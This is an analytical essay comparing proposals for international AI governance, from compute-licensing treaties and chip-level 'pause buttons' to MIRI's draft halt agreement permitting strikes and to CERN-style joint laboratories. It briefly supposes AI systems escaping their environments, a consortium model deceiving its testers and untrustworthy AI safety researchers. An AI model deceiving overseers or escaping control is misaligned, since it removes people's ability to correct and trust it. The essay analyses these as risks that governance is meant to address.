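Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, a treaty would need less enforcement. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they hold that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. These checks are a form of monitoring, which is enough only if both governments prefer restraint. The conditional treaty adds a duty to pause after a bad audit.

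Both the conditional treaty and Plan A rank at force if they must stop a government determined to build superintelligence. Plan A comes much closer to saying so. If the conditional treaty aimed only to control companies whose governments cooperate, it would rank at seizure, like the hypothetical Large Runs Treaty with the same aim.

| Power | Conditional treaty: members | Conditional treaty: outsiders | Plan A: members | Plan A: outsiders |
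|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Stated: audits, reports by cloud providers, inspections | Implied: satellites, customs and financial data | Stated: declared compute, chip counts, audited clusters, open research | Implied: a search for undeclared chips |
| Licensing | Implied: institutes must be satisfied for training to continue | None | Implied: someone must approve or refuse work near the pause level | None |
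| Sanctions | Implied: loss of trade and shared benefits | Implied: the same benefits withheld | Implied: trade penalties short of destroying chips | Implied: refusal to supply chips |
| Seizure | Implied: each government against its own companies | None | Stated in general terms: destruction of a cheat's compute | None |
| Force | Implied: if a government refuses to pause | Implied: the same | Implied: if no shut-off works | Implied: the same |

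## Treaties that cap and license training runs

A licensing treaty requires developers to get permission before they train a model, whereas a conditional treaty lets them keep training until someone finds a danger. Licensing treaties usually also set a cap, a size above which no training run is allowed. The decision comes before there is a powerful model to steal or be tempted by, but also before anyone can test it.

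Four texts set out schemes to cap and license training runs. Miotti and Wasil proposed a global compute cap in *Taking control* (2023) and also drafted a treaty to create one. That draft is now mostly of historical interest. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues (2025), is a larger plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) also aims to prevent superintelligence. He endorses *A Narrow Path* but thinks it would take more political will than his own plan. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes a "pause button" that relies heavily on the chips themselves to enforce the limit.

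### From application to shutdown

Together, these and related proposals describe a procedure that starts at the chip factory. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip a cryptographic identifier when it is made and recording its owner, declared use and every transfer in a central registry. Aguirre describes a way to check a chip's location, in which a station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the station.

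*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, the campaign group where Miotti works, would require developers to get a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants would submit a plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down. Data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 100 H100s, would need a separate compute licence and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A third licence would cover products built on an approved model, and would be automatic unless the product makes the model significantly more capable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) would also require developers to tell the government about their physical security and cybersecurity and share the results of safety tests.

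Under Aguirre's tiers, a system that is strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence needs only registration before training, while one that is strong in all three needs a national authority to approve its safety and security plan. Approval is difficult because officials have to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, which compute thresholds were meant to make unnecessary.

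Chips can enforce a compute limit during the run. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which a chip receives a budget of operations and stops or slows sharply when it has used it up. The next licence can arrive on a physical device, so this works even in a data centre with no internet connection. Suppose a company has permission for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 60,000 H100s, which would take almost five months at 40% efficiency. If each licence lasts a week, the company can still use up to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after losing approval, about 5% of the run. With 30-day licences, it can use about a fifth. Shorter licences are safer, but each renewal is another chance for delay or political interference.

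A budget of computing operations doesn't show what the operations are used for. A company could get a budget for serving customers and spend it on training, or split one large training run into several small ones, so someone still has to inspect the work or check secure records of it.

The authority also needs a rule for counting the computing used to train a model. Aguirre would count everything that contributed to the model, including the training of any other model whose output it learned from. If a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model to imitate one that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the small model counts as slightly more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This closes a loophole, but only if developers keep honest records of where their training data came from.

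Controls can continue after training. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest having chips encrypt a model's parameters so that nobody can run it elsewhere until an oversight body releases a key. This would slow theft and premature release but wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model on its own machines. If the authority refuses permission at any stage, it can let the chips' licences lapse. Under ControlAI's plan, a safety board could also order a shutdown, and the regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges.

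### Thresholds a thousand times apart

The table below gives the thresholds in the four texts, with the halt Scher and colleagues proposed for contrast. Most of the figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

| Text | Training ban above (FLOP) | Lighter rules from (FLOP) | Speed limit (FLOP per second) | Lighter rules on speed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹, safety regulation | None | None |
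| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, licence | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷, licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, registration | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸, reporting and remote permission |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵, as an example | None | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²², monitoring | None | 16 H100s, monitoring |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10²⁵ ban as a strict limit, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

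The thresholds for the bans range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. In 100 days, about 290 H100s could reach the lowest and 290,000 could reach the highest. A ban at 10²⁷ therefore affects a few very large companies and governments, while one at 10²⁴ also covers many smaller organisations. The 2023 draft's safety rules started at 10²¹ FLOP, which a single server with eight H100s reaches in less than four days. The draft also defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers mostly train at 16 bits or fewer, so on a literal reading much of their work would not have counted.

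The caps differ mainly because the plans leave different amounts to regulators. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* let officials examine projects across a wide band between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, and ban larger ones in case officials misjudge a project. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous development altogether, so their ban has to be low enough to leave a margin for better algorithms. Accepting a high cap therefore requires trusting regulators to refuse dangerous projects.

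A fixed limit also becomes stricter as the industry grows. When Aguirre chose 10²⁷, no one had used that much compute to train a model. Belfield put the largest run at 10²⁶ in 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years, or about 4.5 times a year. If that pace has continued from Belfield's figure, the largest runs are now close to 10²⁷. This projection is rough because developers rarely publish the real numbers, but the hardware exists. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and 290,000 chips is less than 2% of that. A cap that once left the leading companies room to grow would now block their next models, and a ban at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ would be far below the compute used to train models already in use.

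Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed, applies to running a model. It is meant to stop a developer from making up for a smaller model by running it with enormous computing power. If the limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in *A Narrow Path* applies to a cluster used for training, a run at that speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would be tighter than a cap at that total.

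### Who grants the licence

A national regulator has the practical advantage that it can fine a company, enter its premises and call the police. ControlAI would turn the existing AI safety institutes into independent national regulators. In the United States, Congress would have to pass legislation to do this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that requiring licenses for AI hardware and for creating or releasing frontier systems would probably require substantial new legislation.

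Other countries would also have to trust the regulator. China would need to believe that an American agency would refuse a license to the leading American company, and the United States would need to believe the same of a Chinese agency that answers to the Communist Party. Each refusal would hold back a national champion and benefit a rival. National licensing takes little sovereignty from a state, but it needs enough foreign monitoring to show that refusals are real.

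International licensing avoids the conflict of interest by giving foreigners a say over a country's most valuable projects. The 2023 draft postponed this problem by committing its parties only to negotiate in good faith to create an enforcement agency, which could later adjust the thresholds. It would have taken effect after two ratifications. Miotti and Wasil's paper paired the cap with a multinational consortium that would develop advanced AI itself.

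Under Aguirre's proposal, the US government first asks companies to halt runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't follow. It then introduces registration and chip controls within about a year. After that, the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories create an agency modelled on the IAEA, and the chips report their use directly to it. National authorities still approve projects below the cap, but only an international agreement can raise it. Governments would probably prefer this because it leaves routine decisions to them, but the agency could not refuse a dangerous run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP that a national regulator had approved.

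Aguirre suggests that chips might enforce a shared decision by requiring signatures from several "governors", the parties whose permission keeps them running. If there are five governors and a licence needs three signatures, any three can block it by refusing. The United States and China would probably each want a veto over the other, so every licence would need both signatures. Either could then stop the other's AI industry during a dispute about tariffs. The power to withhold a signature makes international licensing effective against a country that cheats, but it also gives a great power a reason not to join.

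### When a refused applicant trains anyway

If a company starts a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after a regulator has refused permission, any of the four plans can stop it, provided the company's government wants to. None of them needs a power stronger than seizure to do so. The 2023 draft requires each state to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for halting a training run. Under *A Narrow Path*, national regulators can shut down a project and permanently revoke its licences. In the other two plans, the chips stop working when their permission expires.

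A project that has been refused a license is much harder to stop if a government backs it. Parties to the 2023 draft would report the project to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. The draft contains no penalty of its own and lets a party withdraw on six months' notice if it thinks its supreme interests are at stake.

The national regulators in *A Narrow Path* cannot be expected to overrule their own governments. Koopmanschap and Barten list kill-switches among the plan's measures, but no export controls on AI chips. If the host government controls the switches or can disable them, other states would need to use force to achieve the plan's aim of stopping everyone for 20 years.

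*Keep the Future Human* and the pause button both depend on chips that can resist tampering by the government that owns the data centre. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a software update could bring offline licensing to existing chips within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Someone might also forge a licence. Tamper-proof limits built into the hardware would need several years of research. Until then, the plan relies on penalties such as fines, export bans and the loss of software updates, which a government with a large stock of chips could endure for the months a training run takes. A state that makes its own chips can also decide which limits to build into them.

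Under Aguirre's plan, the United States could also respond to a country that refuses to stop by lifting its own pause. That would worry a government that prefers mutual restraint to a race. It would reduce the advantage of a government that is already racing, but it would also remove the limit. Both plans therefore imply using force against a state determined to continue, unless the locks hold.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

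These treaties limit training compute, which measures danger only indirectly. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite Sara Hooker's objection that training compute is a questionable proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Aguirre concedes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A small model trained on hazardous biological data might be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* adds that smaller models are freely available and good enough for many uses, which makes licensing by scale less practical.

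Supporters usually reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models worth examining. Scholefield and colleagues call it an "initial filter". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that performance tracks compute closely enough to target a desired level of risk, despite occasional surprising leaps. The threshold exempts developers below it, and tests can clear a harmless model above it.

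This is a good defence of licensing from 10²⁵, but a weaker one of a ban at 10²⁷. A ban has no second stage at which someone can show that a large model is safe, so its supporters have to argue that a rule inspectors can check is worth losing the benefits of larger models. That argument is reasonable if the alternative is superintelligence that nobody can control, but weak if larger models are merely more useful.

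Dangerous models trained with less compute than the threshold need a separate rule. The 2023 draft bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute, and ControlAI would prohibit systems that improve other AI systems or escape their environments. Inspectors cannot verify compliance with these bans by counting chips.

Licensing also risks regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* describes the lobbying for licensing in these terms. A high threshold protects small developers, but those that grow large enough to compete must satisfy a regulator that the incumbents know well. A treaty could make this worse, because changing a bad rule would require other countries to agree.

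### Power profiles

All four plans rank at seizure for stopping companies whose governments cooperate. They rank at force for stopping a government determined to build superintelligence, though the need for force is only implied. *Keep the Future Human* and the pause button could drop to seizure in that case if their chips resisted tampering by a state and accounted for nearly all the world's computing power.

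| Power | Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Members: stated, mostly self-reporting. Outsiders: implied | Members: stated, inspectors and a chip registry. Outsiders: implied, satellites | Members: stated, chips report their use. Outsiders: implied | Members: stated, registry, audits and challenge inspections. Outsiders: stated, tracking of chip shipments |
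| Licensing | Members: implied, developers must show they meet safety rules. Outsiders: none | Members: stated, national regulators. Outsiders: none | Members: stated, national approval and remote permission. Outsiders: implied, for chips from member states | Members: stated, renewable chip licences. Outsiders: stated, refusal to renew after a chip moves to a prohibited country |
| Sanctions | Members and outsiders: implied, through the Security Council | Members and outsiders: implied | Members: implied. Outsiders: stated, export controls | Members and outsiders: stated, fines and trade restrictions |
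| Seizure | Members: stated, each state halts its own developers. Outsiders: none | Members: stated, shutdown orders and kill-switches. Outsiders: none | Members: stated, withheld permission. Outsiders: implied, for chips from member states | Members: stated, disabled or confiscated chips. Outsiders: stated, lapsed licences and customs seizures |
| Force | Members and outsiders: implied | Members and outsiders: implied | Members and outsiders: implied if the locks fail | Members and outsiders: implied if the locks fail |

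## A full halt led by the United States and China

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most explicit of the published proposals about enforcement. One of its fifteen articles lists cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes among the actions a member state may take, whereas the licensing plans only imply that someone might have to attack a data centre.

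All four authors work at MIRI. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition and draw in the rest, offering access to supervised AI chips to governments that joined and imposing sanctions on those that still refused.

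### The limits

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the parameters of many of them. Nobody can recall those copies, so the draft lets people keep using them but limits how much further anyone can train them.

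To get a run approved, a developer submits its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then agree in writing. They also check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list. A technical body that answers to the two governments can pause the run if the model starts to look dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run at the upper limit at around a million dollars. A run at the lower limit would therefore cost about $10,000, so a Chinese inspector could veto an American university project with an ordinary budget.

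Members must also register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed, these chips perform 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners keep their chips and can still run existing models on them, although some owners would have to move small clusters into larger data centres.

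The deadlines for finding these clusters are inconsistent. Article V gives members 120 days to locate and consolidate all of them. In Appendix D, which describes the search, monitoring is expected to begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100, but the rest can take two years. A hidden cluster of 90 H100s would pass the ban level in about 130 days, so it could finish five forbidden runs in two years.

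MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably. A commenter on MIRI's explanation argued that the thresholds should be based on what states can enforce. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could do the computation in little more than a day, and no inspectorate could police that. MIRI chose low limits anyway because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. That is a good reason for a low limit, but it doesn't make the ban enforceable against clusters just above it. In practice the agreement would depend on finding hidden clusters of several thousand chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000.

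The limits also depend on the assumption that existing models are fairly safe to run, which was the paper's view of the models available in August 2025. The paper warns that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors will have to check what people use it for, which is harder and more intrusive than checking for training. Models have become far more capable since August 2025, so negotiators who started now would probably need those checks from the beginning.

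### Following up a suspicion

Articles X and XI set out what happens if, for example, American analysts notice an unregistered warehouse drawing seven megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, in a third member state.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of concern | Any member | None |
| Acknowledgement | The accused state | 36 hours |
| Clarification | The accused state | 5 days |
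| Approval of a challenge inspection | The council (the United States and China) | None |
| Access to the site | The accused state | 24 hours after the council's call |
| Finding and remedy | The council | None |

Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state ten days to clarify, and halved the time because AI develops quickly. They think even five days may be too long. At the speeds they assume, 10,000 H100s pass the ban level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, before the acknowledgement is due. The procedure can therefore only establish that such a run took place and remove the hardware before the next one, which is tolerable if the ban level is well below the dangerous level.

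The notice also gives the suspect five days' warning, which is enough time to move two or three servers by van. A violator with 10,000 chips in a warehouse can do little in that time, especially as other members may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it during the last 24 hours. Article X seems to let a state request an inspection directly, so a careful accuser would do that and skip the correspondence.

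Under this procedure, inspectors may visit any one member at most 20 times a year. The accused state has a say in who comes, but the technical body keeps lists of people approved in advance to avoid delay. Appendix D suggests inspecting places with very high power use, perhaps including every aluminium smelter, to check that none conceals a data centre. In a large industrial country, those inspections alone might use up the 20 visits, if they counted towards the limit.

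*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection. The November draft requires consensus between the United States and China, so either country can block an inspection. To compensate, each country uses its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both.

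If the council finds a breach, it can impose more monitoring or tighter restrictions and require the state to give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for the use of force and related measures. The council has no customs service or army, so both depend on members choosing to act.

### Protective Actions

Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, may act on its own judgement without waiting for the council. The target can be a government or a private group, inside or outside the agreement. Permitted measures include sabotaging a project through cyber operations, interdicting or seizing chip clusters, and using military action to disable or destroy hardware.

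The definitions make this power broader than it looks. Under Article II, anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A laboratory that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a translation model without permission would legally fall into that category. The treaty would then allow an airstrike on the laboratory, provided the strike was necessary and proportionate.

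Force is a last resort, after trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must limit harm to civilians and may not use the article as a pretext to take territory or change a regime. It must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, either at the time of the attack or as soon as security permits. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, or once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. The council then reviews whether the attack was justified, and can apply the same remedies to an attacker that overstepped as to any other violator.

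Most of these safeguards leave the first judgement to the attacker. The requirement to try sanctions first does not apply in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", which could describe almost any large training run. The duty to protect civilians applies "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The later review is a check on a medium-sized power, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The public statement may be the most useful safeguard because it commits the attacker to a limited aim, which gives the target a way to end the attack.

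Members also promise not to treat a justified action as a provocation and not to retaliate. As written, this promise binds the target too. A government that has just lost its largest data centre to a foreign missile would probably not feel bound by it, and some of the governments that matter most to the treaty have nuclear weapons.

The chip registry makes an attack easier. Scher and colleagues note that concentrated chips are easier to watch and disable, and that a credible ability to disable them strengthens deterrence. They decided against requiring data centres to be far from cities, as some military sites are, partly because they expect states could shut most of the centres down without much collateral damage.

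### Why the draft mentions force

Similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already raised it openly in 2023, when he wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All* that states should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Scher and colleagues give two reasons for stating it in a legal text. They think the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows the consequences of a breach. Stating the power explicitly also lets them add rules against its misuse.

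The earlier payoff model can test the first reason. Its condition for keeping the limit, *pL* > 1, assumes that the others respond whenever they detect a breach. If the violator expects a response with probability *r*, the condition becomes *prL* > 1. With a 90% chance of detection and a loss of 4, *r* has to be above 28%. If the violator expects only a 10% chance of an attack, the loss would have to exceed 11.

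Writing force into the agreement helps only if it raises *r*. Article XII uses the word "may", so it doesn't oblige anyone to act. It does make acting easier, because the other members have agreed in advance not to punish the attacker. It might also prevent a war caused by a government carrying on because it wrongly thinks its rivals are bluffing. These effects are probably significant when a large coalition faces a small state. Between the United States and China, *r* depends much more on fear of escalation, which no article can do much about. A reader of *The Coalition*, a follow-up essay from MIRI, similarly argued that fighting each other over AI would be very risky for the two powers, and that keeping it from everyone further behind would be much less risky.

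MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) weakens the case for deterrence. In it, David Abecassis, one of the draft's four authors, compares the agreement to a wartime alliance such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union. He argues that such coalitions exist to defeat threats, whereas a defence pact like NATO exists to deter them. He expects that some powerful actors will be so attracted by superintelligence that no threat will stop them, and that others will have to make it impossible for them to build it. If he is right, a clear warning would not stop these actors, and states would have to use force. The authors' second reason, the rules against misuse, would then be the better one.

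MIRI's post on states outside the agreement describes how force might fail. If members discover a forbidden project, they will probably try to sabotage it. But members that have their own chips and aren't sure the sabotage will work may abandon the agreement and race instead. An attack therefore has to look likely to succeed as well as likely to happen.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These attacks show that states sometimes do such things, which is all they say a precedent can show. But the attacks are weaker precedents than the list suggests, because none rested on a treaty clause letting one member strike another on its own judgement. A critic replying to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that Israel's 1981 strike on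 Iraq's Osirak reactor was neither lawful nor authorised by any treaty, although he thought it the right decision. He called an agreement to use force in this way unprecedented and "very incendiary".

The claimed legal basis for Article XII is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, so this claim depends on the argument that the scale and speed of the danger justify acting first. A member would at least have accepted that argument by signing the treaty, but a state that never joined would not have.

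### Political will, length and the way out

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not worried enough to agree to any of this. MIRI replies in its 2026 summary of the draft that many policies lack support until they suddenly have it, and that a crisis, a near miss or a popular movement could change minds quickly. This is true, but both governments would have to change their minds at about the same time. Abecassis imagines a case in which one government is fairly sure superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has serious doubts about going ahead. The second government would still have to admit foreign inspectors, give up its best prospects in AI and publicly accept that others may bomb it if it cheats. Stating that last condition explicitly in Article XII probably makes the treaty harder to ratify than leaving it unstated.

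Other critics doubt that a treaty is the right instrument. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly and proposes newer arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. That separation might calm a military rivalry, but it wouldn't address the concern behind the halt, because a superintelligence that escaped from a civilian laboratory would be just as dangerous.

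The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, and that leaders can shorten a long halt more easily than they can extend a short one. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. They also reject the idea that AI systems could soon do the safety research and so end the halt early, because the first systems able to help might be neither good enough at the work nor trustworthy.

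A long halt has more time to fail, however. If, for illustration, an agreement had a 3% chance of collapsing in any year, it would have a 14% chance of collapsing within five years and a 60% chance within thirty. The length matters for enforcement because the threat of force has to remain credible through many changes of government in both countries. The paper concedes that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

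Another objection is that the halt would be hard to end. The draft sets no end date, and its articles contain no test that would allow training to resume. Elsewhere, the paper suggests conditions for resuming: a safety field with years of success, broad agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project that proceeds carefully. The council can amend the agreement at any time and must hold a review conference every three years. But ending the halt requires the United States and China to agree that superintelligence has become safe, so a government that was behind when the halt began, or that disagreed about the evidence, could keep it in place indefinitely.

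Safety research also has to continue during the halt, or the conditions will never be met. The draft allows special permission for safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers who think they need to study more powerful models would have to persuade the technical body, and either government could overrule its decision.

### Getting there in stages

Appendix C describes how the two countries might build up to the agreement. The authors call it a hypothetical path and give no dates.

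The plan begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Each country also starts tracking its own chips and declares some of the results. In the second stage, they set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. They also exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would fit in this stage but cover only a small part of it. In the third stage, the two countries negotiate the limits and test the inspection methods, and the full agreement takes effect in the fourth. Two more stages cover the research needed to make superintelligence safe and, eventually,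 its development.

The first three stages require little more than monitoring, most of it voluntary. The fourth adds licensing, the surrender of chips and the right to use force all at once. Going slowly would thus give the two governments practice at sharing information, but not at accepting a foreign veto or punishing a breach, which they are most likely to resist. Chips would also spread and training would become more efficient during the early stages, and Scher and colleagues give both as reasons not to delay.

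### Power profile

The draft treaty ranks at the level of force because it requires the power to attack both members and non-members. Remotely disabling chips could reduce the need for force. Article VII allows for chips that the council could shut off if it can't verify how their owners use them, though secure versions are expected to take two to five years to develop. Even then, a government with a large hidden cluster would have to be persuaded or attacked.

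| Power | Over members | Over outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Stated: resident inspectors, chip registers, challenge inspections, national intelligence | Stated: national intelligence, which members are encouraged to share |
| Licensing | Stated: American and Chinese approval for runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Stated only for chips they rent in member states |
| Sanctions | Stated: the council calls for them and members apply them | Stated: the same, and members refuse to supply chips |
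| Seizure | Stated: surrender of hardware, or seizure by another member | Stated: interdiction or seizure by any member |
| Force | Stated: cyber sabotage and strikes by any member, as a last resort | Stated: the same |

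## Joint laboratories on the model of CERN

Governments could also build advanced AI together instead of halting it. Scher and colleagues would eventually let a single, globally monitored project resume development, while other writers would start with such a project. These writers often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The name can mean either a shared research centre that works alongside other laboratories or an exclusive consortium, a jointly owned project that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced systems.

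The label "CERN for AI" says very little about what a project would involve. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage listed what his own definition of the term did not specify, including the project's goals, its members and their incentives to take part. Koukoulopoulos (2026) used the label in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* while urging scientists to respond together to AI systems that solve famous mathematical problems.

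CERN does not need to forbid rival colliders, because hardly anyone could afford to build one. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make a similar point about ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, which is too costly and complex for any one country to replicate. By contrast, several companies already train frontier AI models with their own money, so a joint laboratory would have a monopoly only if governments imposed one.

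### Shared research centres

Most European proposals are for a shared centre. In March 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers suggested a "CERN for AI in Science", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. That July Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources" as CERN does. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, turned the idea into a plan for an institution. It estimated that the centre would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each does roughly the work of five H100s, so the total is equivalent to about a million H100s. Even at $30,000 each, about the price of a single H100 in 2025, the chips would cost $6 billion.

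Europe has launched a much smaller project. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that seven countries announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI) in December 2026, a non-profit laboratory with public computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as over €1 billion and reports that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The lab is meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese providers. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens had called in February for a single research centre with long-term public funding, on the condition that nobody dilute or repackage the CERN model, as reported in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

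A joint laboratory needs money, staff and chips, but it doesn't need power over anyone. A dissatisfied member can leave, and outsiders can carry on as before. The laboratory also doesn't limit AI development, and if it succeeds, it will add another competitor at the frontier.

Ho and colleagues describe two joint bodies, neither of them exclusive. Their AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and ITER, would bring leading researchers together to make advanced systems more reliable and harder to misuse. It would need AI companies' agreement to study their models, and the companies might refuse because visiting researchers could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. The second body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lack it. Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting stricter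 AI rules, and that the Collaborative's technology could help monitor compliance. A separate treaty would have to set those rules and provide the means of enforcing them.

### The exclusive kind

MAGIC would be "the world's only advanced AI facility", a heavily guarded site cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else and lower that threshold as algorithms improved. Its scientists would first try to build provably safe equivalents of models about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough.

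Hausenloy and colleagues propose that each member order its cloud-computing providers to block larger runs. They argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring because providers already track what their customers do. But providers could not block runs by a company or an army that owns its chips. The paper does not settle the rules for enforcing the ban.

The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed a joint laboratory and a separate monitoring agency. The laboratory would carry out all frontier training, and only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute.

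*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes a different approach, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States and eight allies would found the project and hire one or more AI companies to do the work. They would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and eventually build superintelligence. To train their own models above 10²⁷ FLOP, members would need the project's approval and would have to show that those models could not do much to automate AI research. China could join later.

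MAGIC would gain time by stopping everyone else, while Forethought's project would gain it largely by getting far ahead. Both would have to restrict a European centre of the size the Centre for Future Generations wanted. With a million H100-equivalents, that centre could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about a month.

### Why a monopoly needs a ban

If a consortium's model showed signs of deceiving its testers, the scientists might ask for two years to find out why. The delay would protect the world only if nobody else reached the same capability in the meantime, because an outside company that did would create the same danger.

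The outsider would also have an easier job. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs carry a "safety tax", meaning they are slower to develop or less capable, and that competition therefore favours unsafe systems. None of the safer designs they mention could keep up with an ordinary model given more compute. A more cautious consortium is therefore likely to fall further behind.

A government that joins pays its share, sends some of its best researchers and gives up a project it would have controlled alone. If outsiders can still build the same system, it gets little protection in return. This is its worst result in the earlier payoff table, where it keeps the limit while its rival races. The consortium would then be another competitor in the race, and the government would either press it to hurry or keep a secret team at home in case it lost.

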